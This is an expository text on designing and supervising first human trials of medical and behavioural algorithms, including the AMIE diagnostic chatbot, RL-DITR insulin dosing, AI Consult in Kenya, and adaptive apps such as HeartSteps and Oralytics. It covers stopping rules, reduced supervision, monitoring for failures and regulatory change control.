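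But if developers can't ask bystanders for consent, they have all the more reason to limit the danger to them. A board could answer the objection about endless bystanders by considering only people whom a failure could directly injure during the trial. For the insulin adviser, the board would check that patients don't drive until the last dose has worn off, but it wouldn't have to predict the program's effect on the whole health system. For a driverless car, it would check that the program can handle a pedestrian outside a crosswalk before the car enters public roads.

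## Designing the first trial with people

The team running a first trial has to decide who may take part, what the algorithm may do to them, who can intervene, when to stop and what to measure. An ethics board can approve or refuse the trial.

### Limits, supervision and stopping rules

The team usually admits only people who resemble those in the earlier tests and excludes anyone for whom a mistake would be especially dangerous. It also limits the actions the algorithm can take, much as a drug trial starts with a low dose.

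A person who can intervene protects participants only if there is time to act before the harm occurs. A doctor has time to question an insulin dose before a nurse injects it. Nobody can react fast enough when a prosthetic leg makes its wearer stumble, so a trial of the leg needs a safety harness and a limit on the motors.

Some stopping rules end a single session, such as one conversation or one treadmill walk, and others halt the whole trial. Suppose a team plans to treat 20 patients with a new insulin policy. The team would tolerate a glucose reading below 54 mg/dL in 5 percent of patients, but not in 25 percent. It could halt the trial as soon as a set number of patients have had such a reading.

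| Halt when this many patients have had a low | Chance of halting if the true rate is 5% | Chance of halting if the true rate is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 98% |
| 3 | 8% | 91% |
| 4 | 2% | 77% |

Halting when a third patient has an adverse event seems a reasonable compromise. This rule would rarely end the trial of an acceptable policy, and it would stop half of the trials of a dangerous one by the eleventh patient treated. If the event is a seizure, the team should halt at the first.

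With so few participants, the main outcomes should concern safety and use. The team counts harms and near misses, and records how often people finish a session, follow the output or override it. DECIDE-AI, Vasey and colleagues' reporting guideline for early clinical evaluation, covers these outcomes among its 17 AI-specific and 10 general items. Researchers who follow the guideline report the program's intended use and users, any changes made to the program during the study, its errors and malfunctions, and how far users agreed with it. This helps readers learn more from a trial, but it doesn't make a badly designed trial safe.

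### AMIE at a Boston clinic

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a language-model system that questions patients about their symptoms and suggests diagnoses. In earlier studies with trained patient actors, it did about as well as primary care doctors and in some respects better, though the doctors had to use text chat, which is not how they normally see patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes its first trial with real patients seeking urgent care. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit to a large primary care practice in Boston.

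AMIE asked about the patient's complaint, summarised its understanding so the patient could correct it, and then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The clinic sent the doctor a transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up, but the researchers stored it without showing it to the patient or the doctor.

Patients could take part only if they had a single complaint and clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. The hospital's ethics board required the researchers to exclude known pregnancies. Brodeur and colleagues also excluded mental health complaints, because the earlier simulated studies had not covered them. Limiting a first trial to what the simulations covered is a sensible rule for other trials too. Despite these exclusions, two of the 114 patients who began a chat turned out to have an excluded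 concern, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. In both cases, the patient wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for the visit. A system therefore has to be reasonably safe even for people whom the trial excludes, at least until someone notices that they are ineligible.

The researchers started with ten patients, then paused recruiting while they read every transcript and checked that the supervision worked. They resumed without changing the protocol.

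A physician watched every chat live over a video call, with the patient's screen shared and the physician's own camera and microphone off. Seven physicians shared this work. They had instructions to interrupt in any of four situations:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress related to the conversation with the AI
- a potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
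- a request from the patient to stop

After the chat, the supervisor held a debrief with the patient to answer questions and correct anything AMIE had got wrong.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats. By the rule of three, a true rate of about 3 percent could still produce that result. If all 1,452 urgent care visits at the clinic during the study had started with a chat, a rate of 3 percent would have meant about 44 stops. The evidence for each version of the system is weaker. Responses had become slow, so after 50 chats the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but 50 chats without a stop rule out only rates above about 6 percent.

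The supervisors spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The first two come close to meeting the criterion of potential clinical harm, and a stricter supervisor might have stopped those chats. If all three counted as safety events, the rate would be 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent.

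Eight weeks after the visits, three physicians established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's first suggestion was correct for 56 percent of the 98 patients who attended their visit. The correct diagnosis was among its first three suggestions for 75 percent and somewhere on its list for 90 percent. However, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of these patients. Their final diagnosis often relied on the judgement of a clinic doctor who had been sent AMIE's list and might have been influenced by it.

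Other physicians rated the diagnoses and plans of AMIE and the clinic doctors without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) points out that the doctors could examine the patient, read the medical record and draw on their experience of the clinic. The doctors could also read AMIE's transcript, so the ratings don't compare AMIE with doctors working alone. The trial also can't show that the chats improved care, because every patient chatted with AMIE.

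Patients in the trial rated the conversations lower than actors had in the earlier studies, and fewer than half felt that AMIE was honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Actors had less reason to worry about confidentiality because the medical history they described was not their own. The trial also exposed a practical problem that no simulation would have shown. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, doctors said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit.

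### RL-DITR in 16 inpatients

Wang and colleagues tested their insulin policy, RL-DITR, in more stages but on fewer people. They trained it on a simulated patient model, then ran four comparisons involving doctors or patients.

| Stage | Cases | What happened to the policy's doses |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded review at a hospital that supplied training data | 40 patients | Specialists rated them; no patient received them |
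| Blinded review at another hospital | 40 cases | Specialists compared them with the doses patients had received |
| Bedside study | 40 plans for 20 patients | Doctors used the plans they accepted |
| Single-arm trial | 16 patients | Doctors gave them unless they objected |

In the second review, the specialists preferred the policy's plan in 64.2 percent of comparisons, and in 65.8 percent when they repeated the exercise at least two weeks later. Their preferences were stable, but this does not show that the preferred doses would have worked better.

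The trial admitted adults up to age 75 with moderately to poorly controlled diabetes. It excluded pregnant women and patients awaiting surgery, among others. Patients did no scheduled exercise and kept their other diabetes drugs unchanged. Both conditions, along with the standard hospital meals, made the glucose results easier to interpret but less representative of ordinary life.

Wang and colleagues also report that patients' time in the target range rose from 61.4 percent on the first day to 85.5 percent on the last. Time below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL) barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3 percent. No patient had a severe low (a reading under 2.2 mmol/L or an episode that required another person's help) or high glucose with ketosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. In so small a group, the steady time below range is more informative than the absence of severe lows, because a sensor measured it day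 and night. It suggests that the policy did not lower average glucose simply by pushing patients too low.

Doctors based the doses on seven finger-prick readings a day, not the sensor data. The researchers also left the sensor's low-glucose alarm off. This kept the alarm from influencing treatment, but the last scheduled reading was at bedtime, so staff could have missed low glucose during the night. A safer design would keep the alarm on at a low threshold and count each alarm as a safety event.

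The closest thing to a larger follow-up is the randomised trial in 149 inpatients described earlier, run by an overlapping research team. Ying and colleagues report that their insulin system, iNCDSS, matched senior physicians on past cases and proved feasible in a proof-of-concept trial, a history much like RL-DITR's. However, they began recruiting in October 2021, months before the 16-patient trial opened, so the smaller trial's results could not have shaped the larger one's original design. Patients' glucose was between 54 and 70 mg/dL for 3.3 percent of the time with the system and 3.1 percent with the physicians, and neither group had severe hypoglycaemia. These results support RL-DITR only to the extent that the larger trial's algorithm matches it. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised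 trials, points out that the label "AI-assisted" covers diverse computational methods.

### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

Two Kenyan studies of AI Consult show how a tool can do well in its first trials and still not make patients noticeably healthier. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult into its electronic records. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by an internship. As the officer fills in the record, a language model (GPT-4o in both studies) checks it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

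*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a rollout to about half of the clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Who was randomised | Clinicians | Clinicians |
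| Main outcome | Errors in the visit notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| How researchers measured it | Physicians rated a sample of 5,666 notes | Phone calls on days 3 and 14, then review by family physicians |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, feedback and recognition | No added incentives |
| Result with the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Failure in 2.2% of patients, against 2.0% without it |

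Korom and colleagues' figures imply that raters found a treatment error in the clinicians' notes for more than half of the visits without the tool. In the later trial, only about one patient in fifty had a treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Most errors raters see in notes must therefore do no measurable harm within two weeks. Many infections clear up even after a poor prescription.

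Notes are also an imperfect record of care. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. Such random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, but it makes the size of the improvement uncertain.

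Korom and colleagues asked patients how they felt eight days later. With the tool, 3.8 percent were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60 percent of patients had no follow-up data. In the later trial, the researchers lost track of only about 1 percent.

In the 2026 trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with it (adjusted odds ratio 0.77). The adjustment matters because the share of patients whose clinician had the tool varied between clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics like the first, the raw rates make the tool look worse than it is.

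The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8 percent increase. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. The trial makes a large increase in failures unlikely, but it can't distinguish a useful benefit from none.

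Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. If failures instead fell by 13 percent, as treatment errors did in the first study, the failure rate would drop from 2.0 to 1.74 percent. Detecting that drop would take about 130,000 patients under the trial's own assumptions about clustering and statistical power.

The two studies agree better than their headline results suggest. In the 2026 trial, physicians again judged the clinicians' notes to be better with the tool, and more often considered the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. A 13 percent reduction in failures is also well inside the trial's confidence interval. Two features of the later trial could have reduced the measured effect. It used none of the first study's extra encouragement, which seems to have mattered. In the first month of that study, before the coaching began, treatment errors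 fell by only 4.3 percent, which could have been due to chance. The later trial also began enrolling four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in its control group may already have used AI Consult for weeks. Clinicians who used it in the first study learned to avoid triggering some red alerts, and they may have kept those habits.

Trials of this size need safety monitoring by people who aren't running them. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, an independent board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could have recommended suspending or ending the trial. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool, but the team cautions that the trial could not rule out rare harms.

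### What the supervisor changes

Supervision makes a first trial safer, but it also affects the results. Let $p$ be the share of dangerous outputs and $c$ the share of these that the supervisor catches. In a trial that counts interventions, the expected rate is

$$p \cdot c$$

If AMIE's supervisors would have recognised only half of the dangerous chats, the upper limit on such chats would be about 6 percent instead of 3. In a trial that measures harm to patients, supervision makes the algorithm look safer than it is, because only the uncaught share of dangerous outputs, $p(1 - c)$, reaches patients. The trial team should therefore record and analyse the rejected doses as well as the ones given. In the RL-DITR trial, doctors did not adopt about one recommendation in ten, and we can't tell from the glucose results what those doses would have done.

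Clinicians who oversee a tool may also ignore its good advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. The experts judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases and partly followed it in 573. The Nigerian study of care plans had also found that health workers were poor at separating good advice from bad.

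Supervision fails if the person never sees the warning. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts did not display reliably then, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. Before a first trial, the team should test the whole path from the program to the supervisor's screen, and then log whether each alert arrives.

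People behave differently when someone is watching. AMIE's patients knew a physician could see the chat, which may have made them more careful and less likely to challenge the system with things they had read online. The arrangement also limited who could take part, because patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, and supervisors helped some of them log in and set up the call. An unsupervised version on a phone would reach different patients, who would have to solve technical problems alone.

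### Withdrawing supervision

A physician can't watch every conversation once thousands of patients use a system. Brodeur and colleagues mention lighter forms of supervision already in use. At the French company Alan, a physician rates each of the medical chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. In a trial of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, staff monitored all responses and contacted patients after an inappropriate one. Google has also tested a version of AMIE with actors. This version collects the history but leaves all medical advice to a physician who reviews the case later.

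A team could combine these ideas and reduce supervision gradually.

| Supervision | How long a bad answer could go uncorrected |
|---|---|
| A physician watches live and can interrupt | Seconds to minutes |
| A physician reads every transcript soon afterwards and calls the patient if necessary | About 15 minutes |
| A physician reads flagged transcripts and a random tenth of the rest | A day, or indefinitely if nobody reads that transcript |
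| Staff track only outcomes, such as emergency visits | Days or weeks |

Each reduction exposes participants to new risks and needs its own stopping rule. The team should change one thing at a time. If it stopped live monitoring and admitted patients with phones in the same week, it could not tell which change had caused a problem.

To test the next level, the team could randomly assign chats to the current supervision or the lighter version. In the lighter group, a physician would still watch but interrupt only for an emergency, and would note every other point where they would have stepped in. The team could then see whether the later review catches the same problems and does so soon enough.

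The number of transcripts physicians read limits what the team can conclude. If they read a random 100 of 1,000 chats and find none dangerous, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous chats is about 3 percent, the same as if they had read 100 out of 100. The random sample is necessary because flagging misses any problem the program cannot detect.

Emergencies should be the last cases to lose live supervision. None of the patients in the AMIE trial went on to emergency care, so the trial did not test whether the system would send someone with a heart attack to hospital in time. The team could simulate such cases with actors, but for real patients with chest pain or trouble breathing, a delay of 15 minutes may be too long.

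## When the algorithm keeps learning during the trial

Halfway through the AMIE trial, the researchers replaced the underlying model, which left only 50 chats as evidence for each version. Adaptive algorithms change far more often. An algorithm that updates every night will have updated 59 times by day sixty, and no team can run a separate trial of each version.

Before the trial, the team can test the learning rule, which turns the data so far into the next policy, and the range of policies that the rule could produce. The range matters more for safety. If every policy in it would be acceptable for every participant, bad luck or bad data could still lead the algorithm to a useless policy, but not to a dangerous one.

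Three phone-based programs provide unusually detailed records of this kind of trial. HeartSteps encourages people to walk more, Oralytics encourages dental patients to brush their teeth, and MiWaves helps people aged 18 to 25 cut down on cannabis. The main accounts of the algorithms are *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023), *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The statistician Susan Murphy is an author of all three, and largely the same people designed and judged the algorithms.

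| | HeartSteps | Oralytics | MiWaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 91 | 79 | 122 |
| Decisions to send a message or not | Five a day | Two a day for 70 days | Two a day for 30 days |
| Reward | Steps in the next 30 minutes (on a log scale) | Seconds of brushing, adjusted for later effects of prompts | Use of the app, scored 0 to 3 |
| Data behind each person's policy | That person's | Everyone's | Everyone's, with individual adjustments |
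| Updates | Nightly | Weekly | Daily |

HeartSteps kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 0.2 and 0.8. With five decisions a day, a participant would get between one and four suggestions a day on average, whatever the algorithm learned. An ethics board can judge both extremes before the trial starts. If an insulin policy can choose any dose from 1 to 40 units, some of those doses could cause harm, so limits on permitted doses matter even more if the policy can change.

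The reward also needs checking before the trial, because the algorithm will optimize for it throughout. MiWaves based its reward on app use, on the assumption that people who used the app more would use less cannabis. If that assumption is wrong, the algorithm could succeed at increasing app use without helping anyone use less cannabis.

### Thompson sampling

All three programs use versions of Thompson sampling. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution for the advantage $\Delta$, which is how much more reward it expects from sending a message than from not sending one in the current state. It then sends the message with the probability that the advantage is positive. If the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this probability is

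$$\pi = P(\Delta > 0 \mid \text{data}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose a brushing app starts with a prior for the effect of a prompt that has a mean of 0 seconds and a standard deviation of 17, so it sends a prompt half of the time. After a week, the estimate from the data alone is that a prompt adds 10 seconds, with a standard error of 12. Weighting the prior and the data by the inverse of their variances gives a mean of 6.7 and a standard deviation of 9.8, and the probability of sending a prompt rises to $\Phi(0.68)$, or 75 percent. If the estimate from the data is still 10 seconds after two months, with a standard error of 4, the probability reaches 99 percent. The algorithm explores a lot while it is uncertain and less as the evidence builds up. Under the HeartSteps limits, the probability would stop at 80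 percent.

The starting distribution, called the prior, can draw on earlier studies, and it affects how the first participants are treated before their own data can correct it. HeartSteps took its prior from a pilot study. Oralytics used a prior in which a prompt added about 53 seconds on average if the participant had opened the app the day before, and nothing otherwise. With that prior's variances, plain Thompson sampling would have sent the first morning prompt to about 82 percent of participants who had opened the app and 50 percent of the others.

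### Rehearsing the trial on simulated participants

Designers choose among candidate algorithms on a testbed, a set of simulated participants. They fit a model to each past participant's behavior, let a candidate algorithm interact with the models for the length of the trial, and repeat this many times. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, recommend varying the size of the message's effect, the differences between people, changes over time, and how much data arrives late or not at all. Designers tune each candidate across these conditions and pick one that does well in most of them, sometimes weighing stability or fairness as well as average reward.

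The MiWaves team used data from an earlier study called SARA. Its candidate algorithms differed in how much they pooled data across participants, how complex their reward models were and how often they updated. The Oralytics team mainly had to decide whether to learn one policy from everybody's data or a separate policy for each person. Separate policies can fit individuals better, but each has only 140 decisions to learn from. The shared policy led to more brushing in every version of the testbed, so the team deployed it.

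After the trial, Trella and colleagues built a new simulator from the 72 participants with usable data and repeated the comparison 500 times. The shared policy did better again, averaging 69.7 seconds per session against 69.4. That gain of a third of a second is trivial, though they conclude that pooling was worthwhile. For the quarter of participants who brushed least, the difference was even smaller and could easily be due to chance. The choice the testbed was used to settle seems to have hardly mattered in this trial.

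### A digital twin for HeartSteps

*A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, July 2026) presents the most ambitious testbed so far, a digital twin that simulates a population rather than one particular person. It uses a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into realistic data, in this case a week of hourly step counts. The researchers designed it so that a later suggestion can't affect earlier step counts. Otherwise, a learning algorithm could be tested on simulated participants who respond to suggestions it hasn't sent yet.

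They first trained the twin on data from 1,507 people in All of Us, a national American health study, who wore activity trackers and received no suggestions. Next, they fine-tuned it on data from the second and third HeartSteps trials, which had enrolled heart patients in Seattle. Finally, they adjusted it for the fourth trial, which enrolled overweight, sedentary adults in Southern California. For this step they used only the trial's location and eligibility rules, which could be known before it began. A language model predicted how the new group's days would differ, a task normally done by a scientist.

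Xu and colleagues validated the twin by comparing its simulated participants with the real ones in the fourth trial. The last row of the table shows how samples of the real participants score when compared with the whole real group.

| Simulator | Error in daily step patterns | Error in hour-to-hour correlation | Differences between people (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | 8.34 | 0.071 | 0.28 |
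| Nearest neighbours | 8.62 | 0.223 | 0.04 |
| Linear model | 10.17 | 0.091 | 0.12 |
| Resampling of past data | 10.81 | 0.145 | 0.10 |
| Real participants | 8.30 | 0.023 | 1.06 |

The twin did best on all three measures, and its daily patterns were about as realistic as they could be. At an earlier stage, before it had any HeartSteps data, resampling had produced better daily patterns, so a complex twin isn't always worth building. The twin's simulated people were still far too alike, with only 28 percent of the real variation in this measure. That could bias a test of pooling, because sharing one policy works best when everyone is similar.

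The comparison also mostly concerns how people walk, while a learning algorithm has to learn how they respond to suggestions. In a version of the twin fine-tuned on the fourth trial, a realistic number of suggestions reduced weekly steps by 0.02 percent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to HeartSteps itself, but they acknowledge that the twin may not recover true causal effects, so a fault in the twin could also explain the result. Nobody has yet used the twin to choose an algorithm for a real trial and then checked whether the choice was right.

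### What the simulations left out

Testbeds simulate participants, but many of the failures in these trials happened in servers, databases and toothbrushes. The 2025 workflow article describes several, and *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes others.

| What happened | Consequence | Remedy |
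|---|---|---|
| The MiWaves algorithm and the server that delivered its messages shared one machine, which ran out of memory | Both crashed | Separate components with their own memory, and an alarm when memory runs low |
| MiWaves staff removed fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list still included them | One participant got the decision meant for another | Check that both lists match |
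| A MiWaves bug gave the wrong time of day, one of only three facts the algorithm used | Decisions relied on a false state | Fix the bug and record which version made each decision |
| The Oralytics toothbrush had no storage and sometimes lost its connection | Some brushing data disappeared for good | Plan for decisions without the data |
| HeartSteps used estimated step counts when the real ones were late, then overwrote the estimates | Nobody could reconstruct those decisions | Keep both values |

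Developers could have caught some of these faults by running artificial data through the whole system, including the servers, for as long as the trial would last. They should still expect failures and decide beforehand how the program will respond. In a registered trial, the algorithm is part of the treatment, so improvised repairs make it hard to say what participants received.

Oralytics had three fallbacks. Each morning, the system drew up a schedule of prompts for the rest of a participant's 70 days, so the phone could use the latest saved schedule if the server failed. If the system couldn't make a schedule, it chose each prompt with a probability of 0.5. If data were missing or malformed, the algorithm left them out of its next update. The published log shows problems on about 109 participant-days, roughly 2 percent of the total, and the saved schedules covered 94 of these. Sending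 prompts at random is a reasonable fallback for toothbrushing, but an insulin system should return control to a doctor or to a fixed, tested dosing rule.

Monitoring showed staff when a fallback was in use. Trella and colleagues sort problems into three levels. Red problems affect participants or ruin the data, yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green problems only need to be documented for later analysis. Both trials checked for too many or too few messages and for probabilities outside the allowed limits. Neither trial detected a breach of those limits. Early in the Oralytics trial, though, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the server hadn't waited for all the schedules and had sent blank ones to some phones, which a team monitoring only the algorithm would have missed.

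Full logging lets researchers check the learning rule itself. In Oralytics and MiWaves, researchers recalculated the algorithm's parameters after each update and compared them with the logged ones. This requires saving every input as the algorithm received it, along with the random numbers, the probabilities and the software version. But a log can't recover data the system didn't save correctly, and an engineering fault made the data of seven Oralytics participants unusable.

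### Learning or luck?

For one HeartSteps participant, the algorithm's forecasts favoured sending a suggestion on almost every day of the trial. This pattern may reflect learning, but a similar one could also arise by chance, because the algorithm chooses partly at random and then learns from the results.

In the 2023 study, Ghosh and colleagues tested this by resampling. They counted a participant as a striking case if that participant's forecasts favoured sending at least 90 percent or at most 10 percent of the time. They then fitted a model of each participant's steps, set the effect of suggestions to zero and reran the entire learning algorithm 500 times. Any striking cases in these reruns had to be due to chance.

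The real trial had 18 striking cases among the 63 participants with enough data. About 20 percent of the simulated trials had a more extreme count, so the total alone is weak evidence of learning. However, 17 of the 18 leaned towards sending, and no simulated trial had that many leaning that way. The algorithm had probably learned something real about many of these people, though always sending would have worked about as well for them.

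Better evidence of personalisation comes from people whom the algorithm treated differently in different situations. For 39 of 60 participants, more than in any simulated trial, its forecasts depended consistently on whether their recent walking at that time of day had been regular or erratic. The designers had also expected engagement with the app to matter, but the forecasts depended consistently on it for only 4 of 43 participants, fewer than in the simulations where engagement made no difference. The designers therefore have reason to redefine or drop that measure.

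Trella and colleagues applied the same test to 16 situations in Oralytics. The algorithm seems to have learned that prompts help in the evening when someone has been brushing poorly, has had few prompts and did not open the app the day before, and that they don't help in the morning when someone has been brushing well, has had more prompts and did open the app. Both results go against the prior, which was that prompts would work best after people opened the app. A third apparent result, for mornings when someone has been brushing poorly, could easily have arisen by chance. In the simulator behind these tests, a prompt never makes anyone brush less. This assumption is convenient but hard to justify for people who find prompts annoying.

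Resampling rules out only luck in the algorithm's own choices as an explanation. It can't show that participants became healthier, and the Oralytics article leaves health outcomes to a separate analysis.

Luck can also distort the analysis of a whole trial. Suppose messages have no effect. The estimated advantage will be slightly above or below zero by chance, and its standard error will shrink along with it as the data grow. The ratio $\mu/\sigma$ therefore doesn't converge, and two identical trials can end up with very different probabilities of sending a message, however many people they enrol. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under some conditions, standard estimates of a treatment's effect can then be positive in a fixed share of repeated trials and negative in another fixed share. Oralytics and MiWaves reduced the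 problem by replacing the sharp cut-off at zero with a smooth curve, so that an advantage near zero always leads to nearly the same probability.

### Exploring at a participant's expense

An algorithm that explores gives some participants a worse option so that it can choose better later. HeartSteps kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 0.2 and 0.8. A participant whom suggestions clearly helped would therefore still miss about 20 in every 100, and one who clearly did better without them would still get about 20. These limits kept both choices in the data, which researchers need to evaluate other policies from the records, but the benefit goes mainly to future users.

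For phone messages, most participants seem to have found the burden acceptable. *It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports that MiWaves participants responded to 77 percent of check-ins, and that 82 of the 112 who answered a survey had received no messages at inconvenient times. Others got them in class or in meetings, and one said some messages made them feel guilty. The algorithm's reward would reflect such a reaction only if the person used the app less.

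Pooling data across participants benefits those who enroll later more than those who enroll first. Oralytics enrolled about five people every two weeks, so the first participants got prompts based mostly on the prior, while later ones benefited from what the algorithm had learned from earlier participants. Participants should hear about this before they consent, especially if a wrong choice by the algorithm could harm them rather than just annoy them.

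Developers can restrict exploration in several ways. The simplest is to forbid some actions outright. HeartSteps sent no suggestions when the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving. A second approach, known as a conservative bandit, gives the algorithm a budget for losses. It may try something new only if

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \underline{r}_s \ge (1-\alpha)\, t\, r_0$$

where $r_0$ is the average reward under usual care, $\underline{r}_s$ is a cautious estimate of the reward at decision $s$, and $\alpha$ is the share that the designers are willing to lose. If people usually brush for 70 seconds and $\alpha$ is 5 percent, the total shortfall after 100 sessions can't exceed 350 seconds, provided the cautious estimates hold.

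This budget suits outcomes where later gains can offset earlier losses. It doesn't suit insulin dosing, where a month of good readings can't compensate for a seizure, so each dose needs its own limit. Developers can also restrict how much each update can change the policy, or require a high-confidence lower bound on the new policy's value before it replaces the old one. Small updates would have made sense for the prosthesis users, whose walking scores got worse when the algorithm learned directly on them. These restrictions slow learning, and in a short trial a very cautious algorithm may learn nothing useful.

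### Changes that need no new review

If an ethics board has approved a learning rule, the algorithm can update its parameters every week without further approval. A change to the rule itself, such as a new reward or a code fix, normally needs approval first, unless the team must act at once to protect participants. The protocol therefore has to distinguish updates made under the rule from changes to the rule.

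In the United States, predetermined change control plans serve a similar purpose for devices on the market. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over them in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application. Under the agency's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

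The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A plan could let a manufacturer retrain an insulin adviser on new patients' data, provided each new version passes tests fixed in advance. Turning the adviser into a program that doses patients without a doctor would almost certainly require a new application. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.

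The guidance allows automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals or patients, so it doesn't rule out continuous learning. But the testing requirement fits occasional retraining much better than nightly updates for each patient. An insulin policy that revised itself every night would need an automatic test that could reject a bad revision before the morning dose, and one more day of a single patient's readings is far too little data for that. A more realistic plan would let the policy adjust a few settings within a fixed range, after the manufacturer had tested the whole range, including its extremes.
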